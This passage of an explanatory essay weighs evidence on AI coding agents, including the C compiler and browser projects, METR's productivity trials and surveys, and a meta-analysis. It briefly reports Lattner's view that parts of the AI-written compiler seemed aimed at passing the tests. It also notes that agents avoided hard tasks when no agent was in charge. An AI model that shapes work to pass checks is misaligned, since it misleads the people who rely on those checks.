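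The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) reports that 67% of the device types manufacturers listed between 2002 and 2007 were exempt from review before sale. The FDA gives bedpans and mercury thermometers as examples of exempt devices, and it puts pacemakers in the highest of its three risk classes. This roughly matches the threshold calculation, under which a bedpan needs little proof and a pacemaker needs a great deal. A similar scheme for software would exempt the treasurer's script and concentrate on payrolls and hospital records. It would also have to cover human-written programs.

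It would still be worth testing whether generated code is about as sound as what programmers write for the same purpose. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more bug fixes, which suggests that it isn't always. They also give a reason why the lack of a standard may have mattered less in the past. People wrote code at about the speed at which others could check it, which naturally limited how much unchecked software could pile up. And some employers now expect staff to use AI, so the engineers who have to clean up afterwards may not be free to decline.

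So the reply works as an objection to a general licence for coding agents, but vendors still have to support their promises. A vendor who tells a hospital that an agent's code is safe to rely on owes the hospital evidence for that claim, even if no regulator asks for it.

### Why a finding needs the date of its tools

All evidence about coding agents is about particular versions of them. Andrej Karpathy judged agents poor in October 2025 and good in February 2026. Both judgments may have been right, but quoting the first in March 2026 without its date would have misled people.

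Readers need to know when a study's data were collected, not only when it was published. Xia and Miller's paper appeared in July 2026, but its data run from May 2025 to May 2026, so it combines agents from before and after the improvement that Karpathy noticed and includes none of the models released since. Some researchers help by putting the date in the title, as Becker, Rush and colleagues did with a 2025 trial that Xia and Miller cite, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

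Someone who has met the burden of proof may therefore have to meet it again. Whately observed that the first Christians had to justify a new religion to the world, while in nineteenth-century England the unbeliever had to argue. That reversal took centuries, but with coding agents it can happen within a year. A critic who showed that the tools of early 2025 failed at some task met the burden for those tools. If the critic says in December 2026 that agents still fail at it, that is a new assertion, and the critic should test a current agent or explain why newer ones would share the weakness. "The latest model has fixed that" is also an assertion, and users have often had to take it on trust.

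Evidence that AI can do a task usually stays valid longer than evidence that it can't. If an agent could write a sound booking page in 2025, a stronger one can probably do so now. But a high success rate may not last, because people give better tools harder work and may check the results less carefully.

Evidence about a program is different from evidence about the agent that wrote it. Once the company's generated payroll program has passed its tests and a three-month run alongside the old system, those results remain valid even if a new version of the agent comes out. They apply until somebody changes the program, which will happen when the tax rules next change. If a different version of the agent makes that change, the earlier version's good record is only indirect evidence, and the owner has to test the program again.

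Findings about why failures happen tend to stay true longer than findings about how often they happen. The agent that blocked the clinic's flu bookings lacked a fact that nobody had written down. With a better model, the agent might have asked someone about it, but it still couldn't have found the answer in the code.

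## What success stories and self-reports can show

An anecdote here means a case that somebody tells because of how it turned out. A person who gets a booking page working in one afternoon may well post about it, while someone who ends up with a blank screen usually won't. A true anecdote can prove that something is possible, but it can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many attempts went unreported.

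### One success among a thousand attempts

Suppose 1,000 people with no training in programming each try to build a booking page with an agent that gives them a 1% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, so at least one success is more than 99.99% likely. If the agent worked half the time, at least one success would be practically certain. A reader who sees one post about a success therefore learns almost nothing about whether the agent works 1% of the time or half the time.

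The post is evidence that the agent can sometimes succeed. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success only about 0.1% of the time, so a single genuine success makes a chance that low hard to believe.

An attempt announced beforehand is much better evidence than the triumphant post, even if the resulting page is identical, because people picked the attempt before they knew the result. Say the clinic's receptionist tells everyone on Monday that the page will be ready by Friday. Success is fifty times as likely with the good agent as with the poor one. If the page is ready on Friday, somebody who thought the two agents equally likely on Monday should be about 98% confident that it is the good one.

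One announced success leaves an agent's success rate very uncertain, since even an agent that works only one time in twenty will sometimes succeed. People who announce their attempts are also likely to be more confident, and perhaps more skilled, than those who don't.

### Seven questions for any story

Few stories come with an announcement, so the reader has to ask what is missing:

1. Who chose the task, and did they choose it before seeing what the agent did well?
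2. How many attempts failed first?
3. What did experts do that the headline leaves out?
4. Which existing code or tests did the project rely on?
5. What did it cost, including people's time?
6. Who checked the result, and did they have a stake in it?
7. Does anybody still use it?

Heshie Brody's vibe-coded insurance tool does well on the last question but badly on the third, because it still needed him. Two much more famous projects from early 2026 are documented well enough to answer most of the questions on the list.

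### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A compiler that mistranslates one pattern of source code can silently introduce errors into every program that contains it. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in early February 2026, describes how Carlini, who works at Anthropic, set 16 copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions. Carlini reports that the compiler could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Anthropic's charges for running the model came to just under $20,000.

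The account covers failed attempts unusually well. Carlini had given the same task to the whole Claude 4 series. The early models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project. Because Carlini kept the task fixed and reported the failures, the result is closer to an attempt announced in advance than to a lucky find, although Anthropic might have published nothing if Opus 4.6 had failed too.

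Carlini left the agents to work unsupervised but put a great deal of effort into their environment, finding good test suites, writing programs to check the results, and adding automatic checks when new features began to break old ones. When the agents worked on the kernel, all 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's work. Carlini then used GCC, the long-established free compiler, as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the fault wasn't in the files compiled with the new compiler, and if it didn't, the script could narrow the search. This let each agent work on a different fault.

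Few people without training would have thought of that. The trick also needs a finished, trusted program that does the same job, which a clinic ordering its first booking page doesn't have. The $20,000 excludes Carlini's time and the decades of work behind GCC and the test suites.

The agents had no internet access, but they had learned from existing compilers. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, judged in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that Claude had in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, the two major compiler families, into another programming language. He called the result a milestone, about what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, but saw nothing new in the design. Some of it also seemed aimed at passing the tests, so he expected the compiler to do poorly on programs the tests didn't cover.

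*CCC vs GCC* (2026), another outside test, reports that the compiler compiled all 2,844 C files in one configuration of the kernel without an error, but that the last step, linking them into one program, failed with some 40,000 errors. Carlini had said that the compiler's own linker was still buggy and that the demonstration used GCC's, which may explain part of the disagreement. A version of the SQLite database built with the new compiler gave correct answers but took two hours and six minutes to run a benchmark that the GCC version finished in ten seconds.

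That comparison shows that a tester's most dramatic number can mislead in the same way as a maker's. It makes the compiler look about 700 times slower than GCC, but a single query took up 98% of the two hours, and without it the gap is closer to tenfold. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' article with real measurements in it, found that eight standard test programs lost a little over 70% of their speed on average, which made them more than three times slower.

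The most informative check came from John Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools that generate random C programs to find compiler bugs. In early tests with two of these tools, the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one and 5 of 101 from the other. These are real error rates because nobody selected the programs by outcome. Regehr then cut each failing program down to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the compiler's faults one at a time. After 11 fixes, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 random programs from each tool. For programs of that kind, the remaining error rate is very probably below one in 60,000.

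So Lattner's worry was only partly right. The compiler had faults, but a second AI could repair those that Regehr found, without a redesign. Regehr isn't a Rust programmer (the compiler is written in Rust) and didn't try to understand the fixes. Knowing how to test compilers was enough, and Regehr also noticed when Codex went wrong on a badly prepared example. Regehr thinks many programmers couldn't build a compiler this capable in six months, but also that professionals wouldn't consider it even a useful prototype. Carlini never presented it as a replacement for GCC.

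### A web browser in a week

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* by Wilson Lin, one of its engineers. Lin reported that hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week on a web browser and written more than a million lines of code. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, posted that the browser "kind of works" and that no human had intervened during the week. His post had more than six million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026).

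Two days after Lin's article, the anonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code didn't compile. The programmer checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Three days later, Cursor had added instructions, and Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser window, as described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. It displayed Google's home page and Willison's own site legibly and mostly correctly, with some odd glitches.

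Both reports were probably accurate when they were written. Lin told Willison that the agents were allowed to leave small errors in the code for a while, because waiting for every commit to be perfect would have slowed the other agents down. At the project's peak they made thousands of commits an hour, so 100 commits might cover only a few minutes. Still, Cursor had announced a browser without pointing to a version that anyone else could run, and embedding-shapes was right to ask for one.

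The interview, Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, supplies much of the missing detail. About 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Nobody could steer a run after it started, only stop it, so "no human intervention" is a fair description of that week, but not of the whole project, which Lin had begun in November. Lin had tried and dropped other ways of organizing the agents. In one, twenty agents shared a task list and spent so long waiting for each other that they got through the work of two or three. In another, with no agent in charge, they avoided the hard tasks. In Lin's final arrangement, some agents planned and others carried out the plans.

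The claim that the browser was built "from scratch" also needs qualifying. The agents used outside libraries for drawing and parts of page layout, and Lin said they should perhaps have written some of that themselves. One agent had switched off JavaScript, which most modern sites need, because the browser's own JavaScript engine wasn't ready. The amount of code is also disputed. R&D World explains that a widely quoted count of about three million lines includes other people's code, test files and the agents' notes.

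Cursor gave no cost in dollars. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) repeats an estimate of several million, but the same figure had circulated a few weeks earlier as a chatbot's answer, so it deserves little trust. More usefully, the firm measured the code itself. It scored the code at 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance, among the worst 5% of the systems it sees, and estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a good codebase. The firm sells this kind of analysis, but Gregory Terzian, a maintainer of the browser engine Servo, also found fault with the code. Posting as polyglotfacto, he pointed to a central part that breaks the web standard it cites, and argued that people have to decide the design at every level. Lin says Cursor never meant the browser for real use, only as a way to study large groups of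 agents.

The critic, embedding-shape, then tried the same task. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that embedding-shape, annoyed by the publicity, directed a single Codex agent for three days and got a basic browser in 20,000 lines. It showed Willison's site correctly apart from a missing image. Embedding-shape's forum post, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC*, says the rules were to finish in three days, use no outside Rust libraries and produce versions for three operating systems. The two browsers don't cover the same features, so they can't be compared directly. But the result suggests that a basic page display needed neither 2,000 agents nor a million lines, at least with a capable engineer directing the work. It is also harder to dismiss as salesmanship, because it came from the person who had exposed the first browser.

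Each successful project had an engineer behind it, so the successes support the claim that code has become cheap to produce but give little evidence about what an untrained person can build. All the projects used models from around the start of 2026. Later models could probably get further, but this main lesson for the four claims is less likely to become outdated.

### Stories of failure

The same selection applies to stories of failure. If agents botched only one change in a hundred, 1,000 users making one change each would almost certainly produce at least one failure worth posting about.

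Within hours of the C compiler's release, somebody reported that it couldn't compile "Hello world", the short program beginners start with. According to *CCC vs GCC*, the complaint attracted 288 thumbs-up and more than 200 comments, including "my job is safe". The example had failed on two common versions of Linux because the compiler didn't look in the right folders for two standard files. This was an embarrassing fault in a published example, but it was weak evidence of whether the compiler translated C correctly. Regehr tested that with random programs, and the first results were worse than the "Hello world" failure suggested.

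The engineer whose AI-written features crashed a product twice makes a stronger case, because Newport had also heard from the same person in January, when the tool seemed wonderful. Hearing one user's praise and complaints is better than collecting only complaints. The engineer had never had such quality problems before, which provides a baseline. But the story leaves several of the seven questions open. It doesn't include the number of features that shipped without trouble, and nobody outside the company can check an anonymous account. The story shows that such crashes can happen to an experienced professional, but not how often they do.

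Stephen Robles, whom Tsai quotes, reported that he got a simple coffee-shop finder into Apple's App Store within days, with no coding knowledge. He then tried to build a podcast app and concluded that someone without coding skills couldn't make a good one. Two attempts by one person can't show how often such projects succeed, but they suggest where his limit lay with the tools of the time, which the coffee app alone would not have shown.

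### What 349 technical workers reported

A survey can avoid some of this selection by asking people who haven't volunteered a story. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers.

METR asked about both speed gain, which is how much faster someone does given tasks, and value gain, which is how much more useful work they produce. People often confuse the two. METR illustrates the difference with an academic who uses AI to make a website. Suppose the academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on research as usual and four on the website, which would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the speed gain is a factor of 3.9. But without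 AI the academic would never have made the website and would have spent those four hours on research. There is therefore no value gain if the website is worth about as much as four hours of research, and a gain of a factor of 1.1 if it is worth twice as much. The value gain can also exceed the speed gain, when AI makes possible a very valuable task that nobody could have done before.

The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, one of which was how long the person would have needed to deliver last month's work without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Two of the three versions should have produced matching answers but didn't, so these estimates are rough. In one version, respondents put their value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x a year later.

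METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group it examined. METR suspects that they are wary of their own impressions because they know about its early-2025 trial, which found that developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

METR looked closely at the answers of the seven people who put their value gain at 10 or more on at least two of the questions, and confirmed none of the gains. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that they had overstated the gain. It doubted two more because their descriptions didn't fit what agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. The last two had given too little detail to judge. These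 findings are weaker evidence about the median answer, because the most extreme replies in any survey are the most likely to be exaggerated.

Surveys are also subject to selection, through who responds. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey, while its staff and their acquaintances responded at a much higher rate. Half the sample regularly used Claude Code. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, which may have drawn in some people with no strong opinion. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay.

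### Should people trust their own trials?

The usual advice to a doubter is to try the tools and see. The web developer Baldur Bjarnason argued in 2025, in *Trusting your own judgement on AI is a huge risk*, that this is exactly how people get fooled. He compared trying out a language model to visiting a psychic or a tarot reader. In the Barnum effect, people take a vague statement that would fit almost anyone as an accurate description of themselves. Companies build language models to produce plausible answers, and on this argument users read accuracy into those answers and come away impressed, however intelligent they are. Bjarnason stated his conclusion in the title of a follow-up, *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*.

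The comparison with a tarot reading works less well for judging whether a program works, because a program can be tested. The choir treasurer can compare the spreadsheet with the bank's list, and Regehr could run 200,000 programs overnight. It is much harder to judge whether the tool saved time, because the user would have to know how long the work would have taken without it. Most personal trials don't include a measurement of that, and feeling satisfied after an afternoon's work is a poor substitute. Colin Cornaby, another developer Tsai quotes, compares the urge to try "just one more prompt" to a gambler's faith in the next hand. Beginners have a further problem because, as Chris Nebel says in the same collection, people who ask AI for something they can't do themselves probably can't tell whether it did a good job.

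Expert users reply that they know things no study captures. Carlini learned that an agent doesn't track time and will run tests for hours, so the test program needed a quick mode that ran only a small sample. Lin found that a general model planned the browser better than a version trained specifically for coding. A study that averaged results over many developers wouldn't report either fact, and the models would have changed by the time it came out. Kyle Hughes, also in Tsai's collection, felt he was "doing the best work of my life" while friends of his expected the AI bubble to burst.

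This reply is convincing about technique. When Carlini changed the tests, the agents visibly did better or worse, so experience could correct a mistaken belief. The reply is much less convincing about the overall benefit, because equally experienced people disagree about it. Collin Donnell, whom Tsai also quotes, thought the time lost to wrong turns made using AI "pretty much a wash". *The AI Superstars Who Say a 'Vibe Slop' Crisis Is Coming* (Mims, 2026) reports that two engineers who built the core of the popular agent OpenClaw now warn of a flood of bad and possibly dangerous code. They may all be right about their own work, but if so, none of their experiences can be generalized to everyone else's.

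Bjarnason wrote in *Have I hardened against LLMs?* (May 2026) that he still held roughly the view he had when he first published his book on the technology, that it was useful only for a narrow set of tasks. But anyone who follows his advice to stay away from the tools depends entirely on other people's evidence, much of which describes older models. For the treasurer, a trial takes an hour and a mistake would do little harm. A company deciding whether to reorganize its programming team has more reason to distrust impressions formed over a few enthusiastic afternoons. It could have its programmers write down how long each task should take and then choose at random which tasks to do with the agent, as the programmer Mike Judge did on his own in 2025 by flipping a coin.

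## What controlled experiments have found

Programmers normally choose which tasks to give the AI, and this distorts most comparisons between work done with AI and work done without it. Mike Judge avoided the problem by letting a coin decide. Suppose the clinic's programmer has ten small tasks that take an hour each and ten large ones that take five hours each, and that using an agent doesn't change how long any of them takes. If the programmer gives the agent all the small tasks, the average is one hour with AI and five without, so the agent seems to save 80% of the time. If the agent gets all the large ones, it seems to make the work take five times as long. When a coin decides, each group gets about five tasks of each size, and the two averages are close.

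### What randomising adds

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign the tool to people or tasks at random. This evens out differences between the groups, including ones nobody recorded, such as how tired the programmer was or how confusing the old code was. Researchers could instead compare clinic tasks of similar size, but this kind of matching works only for differences they know about.

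Random assignment balances the groups only on average. If a coin toss assigned each of the clinic's twenty tasks to a group, seven or more of the ten small tasks would land in the same group about a third of the time. Researchers therefore give a 95% confidence interval with their estimate. If they repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. When an interval runs from a loss to a gain, researchers can't tell from it which of the two the true effect is.

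Random assignment doesn't correct for problems that arise before or after it. If programmers keep a task out of the trial, the result doesn't cover it. If they give up on the hardest tasks assigned to be done without AI, the tasks left in that group are easier and the groups no longer match. The choice of measure also matters. For example, a trial that records only time doesn't show what the programmers learned. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a trial of 52 developers in which AI help lowered comprehension scores except when people used it for explanations.

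### Early trials of autocomplete tools

The first well-known trial, by Peng and colleagues, tested GitHub Copilot when it was still an autocomplete tool. Programmers had to write a very basic web server in JavaScript that passed tests they could see. Those with Copilot needed 56% less time. Becker, Rush and colleagues object that this task is unlike most software work, and that the model had probably learned from many similar programs (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). In a later trial by Paradis and colleagues, which also used a task made for the experiment, programmers with AI needed 21% less time.

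Cui and colleagues ran their experiment inside companies and randomly chose which of 4,867 developers got an autocomplete tool. Those who got it completed about 26% more tasks, counted in pull requests. Because the developers were doing their ordinary jobs, the result is better evidence about professional work than a practice exercise would be. But developers decide how much to put into a pull request. If the clinic's programmer starts submitting the booking form and its error messages separately, the count doubles even though the clinic gets the same page.

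### METR's trial in early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted a measure that longer code or smaller pull requests couldn't inflate, so they recorded how long participants took to complete tasks. The participants had described these tasks before they were randomly assigned.

Sixteen experienced developers took part between February and June 2025. They worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to theirs for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, split into tasks of at most two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could still work without it if they thought that would be quicker,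 so the trial measured the effect of having the choice. Most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading tools at the time.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. On a plain comparison of averages, the AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer. By the developers' own forecasts, however, chance had given that group slightly harder work. The researchers allowed for this with an equation that, in simplified form, is

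log(time taken) = *a* + *b* × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + *c* × log(forecast time without AI) + error.

The number *b* measures the difference that remains between tasks with the same forecast. The percentage change in time is exp(*b*) − 1, so the final estimate of 19% longer corresponds to a *b* of about 0.17. The interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so a slowdown is fairly likely for these developers and tools, but it could be anywhere from trivial to severe.

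The developers didn't notice the slowdown. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they expected on average to need 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they believed they had needed about 80, but they had actually needed about 119. Specialists in economics and machine learning who forecast the result from a description of the trial expected 61 or 62. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take long, with correlations of around 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

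Screen recordings suggest that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that the developers had never written down.

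### What the slowdown was like for one developer

Domenic Denicola, one of the sixteen, maintains jsdom, a project of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. Over about a month of weekends, Denicola completed 19 pieces of work, nine of them with AI allowed. The agent made repeated mistakes even when writing large batches of tests for known bugs, which seems like ideal work for an agent. It ignored the examples in neighboring folders, left out the link to the original bug report, and tested things it had made up instead of reproducing the fault a user had reported. Denicola kept correcting the instructions until three or four good tests came out in a row. Then the agent went badly wrong, and Denicola had to start a new session. One batch took 4 hours and 20 minutes, against a forecast of one hour.

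On another task, Google's Gemini kept adding a named constant that the official web standard doesn't contain, even after Denicola objected. The constant followed a pattern used in older parts of the standard. Someone who knew the standard less well might have accepted the addition.

On the tasks without AI, Denicola simply wrote code in a project familiar since 2012. With AI, getting the agent to do a repetitive job with as little help as possible became a game. Denicola found this more fun than writing similar code over and over, but doubted it was faster. This enjoyment suggests one reason developers might remember slow work as quick.

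One person's overruns can't establish the cause, especially since Denicola's forecasts were also wrong on tasks without AI. One task forecast to take 60 minutes took 90, and another forecast to take 20 took six. The wider trial makes the slowdown believable, and Denicola's experience helps explain how it could happen.

Critics of the trial often say that the developers didn't know how to use the tools, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues reply that those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others, and that people showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because the trial had only sixteen developers and any subgroup of them is very small. Denicola, who had little experience with agents, thought the short training was enough.

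So early-2025 tools probably made some experts slower in code they knew well. The trial didn't test untrained people building something like a booking page, and the researchers wrote that their results were consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also thought better models could reverse the result even for experts like these.

### The second trial and its missing developers

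Starting in August 2025, METR repeated its experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 codebases. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

The returning developers appear to have gone from 119 minutes with AI to 82 on a task that would have taken 100 by hand. But neither group's interval excludes a small slowdown, and the ten who returned may differ from the six who didn't. The new developers saved less time than the returning ones, although many of them worked on smaller and younger projects, where the first trial gave reason to expect a larger saving. Chance could explain the difference, since the two intervals overlap widely.

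*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) called the new data an unreliable signal of AI's effect. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do about half their work without AI. One told METR that working the old way was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

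METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to report how long each task had taken. Others didn't finish tasks after the toss had ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. Most of these faults probably made AI look less useful than it was:

| Fault | Likely effect on the measured time saving |
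|---|---|
| Developers who expect the most from AI stay away | Too small |
| Developers hold back tasks they would hate to do by hand | Too small |
| Lower pay | Too small, because fewer enthusiasts join and they submit fewer such tasks |
| Developers leave no-AI tasks unfinished | Too small if they abandon the longest ones |
| Developers do other work while agents run | Too small if they count the waiting, too large if they forget the checking |
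| Finished work differs in quality or amount of testing | Could go either way |

Withholding even a few tasks from a trial can greatly change its result. One participant avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and nineteen ordinary ones, each of which takes two hours by hand and 5% less with AI. If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial will measure a 5% saving. Over all twenty tasks, AI would cut the total from 58 hours to about 38, a saving of 34%. METR's method, which weights percentage changes on short and long tasks equally, would give a saving of about 15% if all twenty were submitted.

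This reasoning assumes that developers know which tasks AI would speed up most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, since its developers expected AI to save them time but it slowed them down. Refusing to work without AI also doesn't prove that it saves time, because people may prefer a tool that makes work less tiring even if it isn't faster.

An outside analysis of METR's data suggests that the developers' expectations were at least partly right. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save an hour or more, and 5% on the rest. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest savings in the data. TFD chose the assumptions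 to favor large savings and had tried other ways of dividing the tasks, so the 20% isn't a best guess. It also can't account for tasks unlike any in the sample, such as the 20-hour one.

METR (2026) thinks it likely that AI saved developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025, but bases this on conversations with participants and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. That assessment seems fair. The second trial makes it unsafe to quote the 19% slowdown as if it applied to later tools, but doesn't provide a reliable figure to replace it.

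### Looking for a better measurement

METR considered several changes to the experiment. Paying more and keeping the experiment short might persuade developers to work without AI. Another option was to randomly assign developers rather than tasks, so that each developer used AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer withhold individual tasks to avoid doing them without AI, but those who depend on AI would have even more reason to refuse to take part, and METR would need more participants for an equally precise result.

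METR also tried to estimate the productivity gain without an experiment. Its *Notes* list a study in which Amy Deng used 5,305 records of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the gain. Such records can show what an agent did, and someone can then estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. But the method can give only an upper limit, because staff also ask an agent for things they would never have made by hand, like the academic's website.

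METR also distinguishes AI's effect on people's old tasks from its effect on their new ones. A trial that fixes the tasks in advance measures the first fairly well but misses work that developers take on only because AI has reduced the effort it takes.

### The fixed-task pilot

METR avoided the problem of refusals in its next experiment by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, the model behind Carlini's C compiler. Each participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, usually for a particular purpose.

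Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, which METR describes as a 1.8-times speed-up. Participants could not choose easy tasks, and both groups had access to AI.

The pilot compares two AI models and includes nobody working without AI, so its figure of 1.8 can't be compared with the 19% slowdown or the savings in the second trial. If people using Opus 4.6 were twice as fast as people working by hand, those using Fable 5 might have been more than three times as fast. If Opus 4.6 gave no advantage, the gain from Fable 5 over working by hand would be about 1.8 times. The pilot's results are consistent with both cases.

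The task also suits an agent unusually well, because the agent can time the script, change it and time it again to see immediately whether it has made progress. With the clinic's double-booking fault, there was no similar score to show whether the nurse could still do the flu vaccinations. The pilot is good evidence that a newer model can help people do this kind of work much faster, but it is not yet known how far this applies to tasks with unclear goals.

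A sudden change in US export rules made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days from 12 June 2026, three days after its release, which allowed a rougher test on everyday work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Most of the first group's pull requests during the suspension named Opus 4.8. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change over the same period in the other. It estimated that having Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

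Developers were not randomly assigned to try Fable 5 in its first three days, and keen early users may have reacted to the suspension differently from others. A larger problem is the outcome measure, the share of pull requests merged within a week. That share was already 92.7% for Fable 5 users before the release, so a better model had little room to raise it. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, submitters had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so for most of this code a merge showed only that the submitter was willing to accept it.

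Hua also looked at output after six other model upgrades. Developers who switched to the new model had 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. That rules out a large increase in merged pull requests, at least in the first week after an upgrade. This is consistent with the pilot, because people with a faster model may attempt harder work or put more into each pull request. But the 1.8 figure from METR's fixed task doesn't show that developers finish 80% more software.

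### Can the studies be combined?

One way to handle so many small and conflicting results is to pool them. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combines 16 estimates of AI's effect on productivity from 14 studies published between 2022 and 2025. Some studies measured time and others measured commits or lines of code, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between the averages with and without AI, divided by the usual spread of results and adjusted for small samples.

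The pooled effect was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, an average programmer with AI would do better than about 63% of those without it, compared with 50% if AI gave no advantage. An effect of 0.33 doesn't mean that programmers with AI did 33% more work.

Results varied widely between studies, and chance within each study accounts for only about 1% of that variation. Maier and colleagues' estimate of the spread of true effects implies that about two-thirds of settings would have an effect between −0.14 and +0.80. A company therefore learns little from the average of 0.33 about what to expect from its own programmers.

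The setting accounted for about a third of the variation. Laboratory experiments averaged 0.73, studies in companies 0.19 and studies of open-source projects 0.01. There were only three company studies and four open-source studies, so the last two averages are too uncertain to rule out a useful gain. Still, the pattern fits the difference between the results from Peng's practice exercise and METR's million-line projects. Studies with a lower risk of bias averaged 0.08 and the rest 0.50, although that difference could be due to chance.

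The paper's conclusion about the trend over time is more doubtful. Its running average stayed level as newer studies were added, and the authors suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. But a running average includes all the old results, so it responds slowly to new ones. Six of the 14 studies tested Copilot, and none appeared after 2025, so they can't show whether the stronger agents of 2026 changed the effect. METR tried to measure this in its second trial.

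Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) disagreed about pooling results, calling it "currently infeasible" in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a systematic review published in November. They found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, while a typical study used about five. Even "time" could mean a stopwatch reading, a percentage guess or an answer in an interview. Reported effects were often positive, but more often in people's opinions than in objective measurements. The 40-point error in METR's first trial is a reason to take that difference seriously.

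Wittig and colleagues have the better case if the aim is one number for AI's effect on programmers. The meta-analysis is still useful for comparing settings, as long as readers remember that each figure rests on few studies. Even within METR's first trial, the effect depends on what is measured. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but developers also produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast. A meta-analysis would therefore record the trial as a loss if it used time, or a large gain if it used lines of code.

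## What benchmarks of unaided AI work show

METR's trials all involved programmers, so their results depended partly on what those people knew and how well they used the tool. In a benchmark, researchers give an agent a fixed set of tasks, let it work alone, check every result in the same way and report the share that pass. No programmer can hold back a task or refuse to work without AI, and researchers can give the same tasks to later models. But they can only use tasks that they can set and mark this way, which limits what they can conclude from a score.

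### A fixed task and an automatic check

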